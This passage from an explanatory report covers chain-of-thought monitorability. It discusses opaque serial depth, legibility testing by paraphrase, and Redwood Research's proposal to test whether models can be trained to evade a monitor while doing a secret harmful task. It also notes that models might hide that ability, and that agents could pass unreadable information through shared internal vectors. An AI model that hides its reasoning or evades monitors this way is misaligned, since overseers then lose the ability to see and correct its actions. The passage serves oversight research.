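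NLS depth also doesn't measure whether a model's chain of thought is readable. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models, with more unclear phrases. Astra's NLS depth would stay the same even if ordinary training turned its chain of thought into gibberish.

Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count text as readable even if it doesn't look like clear English. Requiring clear English would give developers a reason to train the chain of thought to look clear, and that training could teach a model to leave out whatever looks bad. Legibility therefore has to be measured separately. One method is to paraphrase a model's reasoning and check whether the model still reaches the right answers. If its performance falls sharply, it was probably relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words. A small drop is harder to interpret, because unfamiliar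 wording could also cause it.

### Proposals for developers

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, published its *Issue Brief* (2026) in January, months before the Astra debate. The brief recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, until other methods of inspecting models provide similar insight. It also suggests that a developer might give up a small gain in capability to keep reasoning legible. But the advice applies only "all else equal", and the brief says other considerations may override it. It also sets no limit on depth, so a developer could adopt a few loops and still claim to follow it.

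Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies regularly publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The range would cover internal prototypes, so outsiders could learn about a new architecture before its public release.

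An outside evaluator would verify the figures. The evaluator might not need to see the architecture, which companies may not want to share for fear of exposing trade secrets. Interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements could be enough.

Companies would also test whether their models can be pushed into hiding their reasoning. They would give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, while a monitor tries to detect the harmful one. They would first ask the model to avoid detection, then use optimised prompts, and finally train it to evade the monitor. Training matters because a model might otherwise hide its ability to evade. Outside experts would review the results and run their own experiments, for example every six months.

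Each company would also publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. That would make the "all else equal" condition in the Forum's advice easier to check.

Depth figures would still miss some hidden communication between agents. If agents share parts of their stored attention data, they can exchange a lot of unreadable information while adding little to the longest path. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate or store shared memories in internal vectors. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation a group of models can do without passing through readable text. A thousand agents working in parallel could do a thousand times as much unreadable work as one agent with the same depth.
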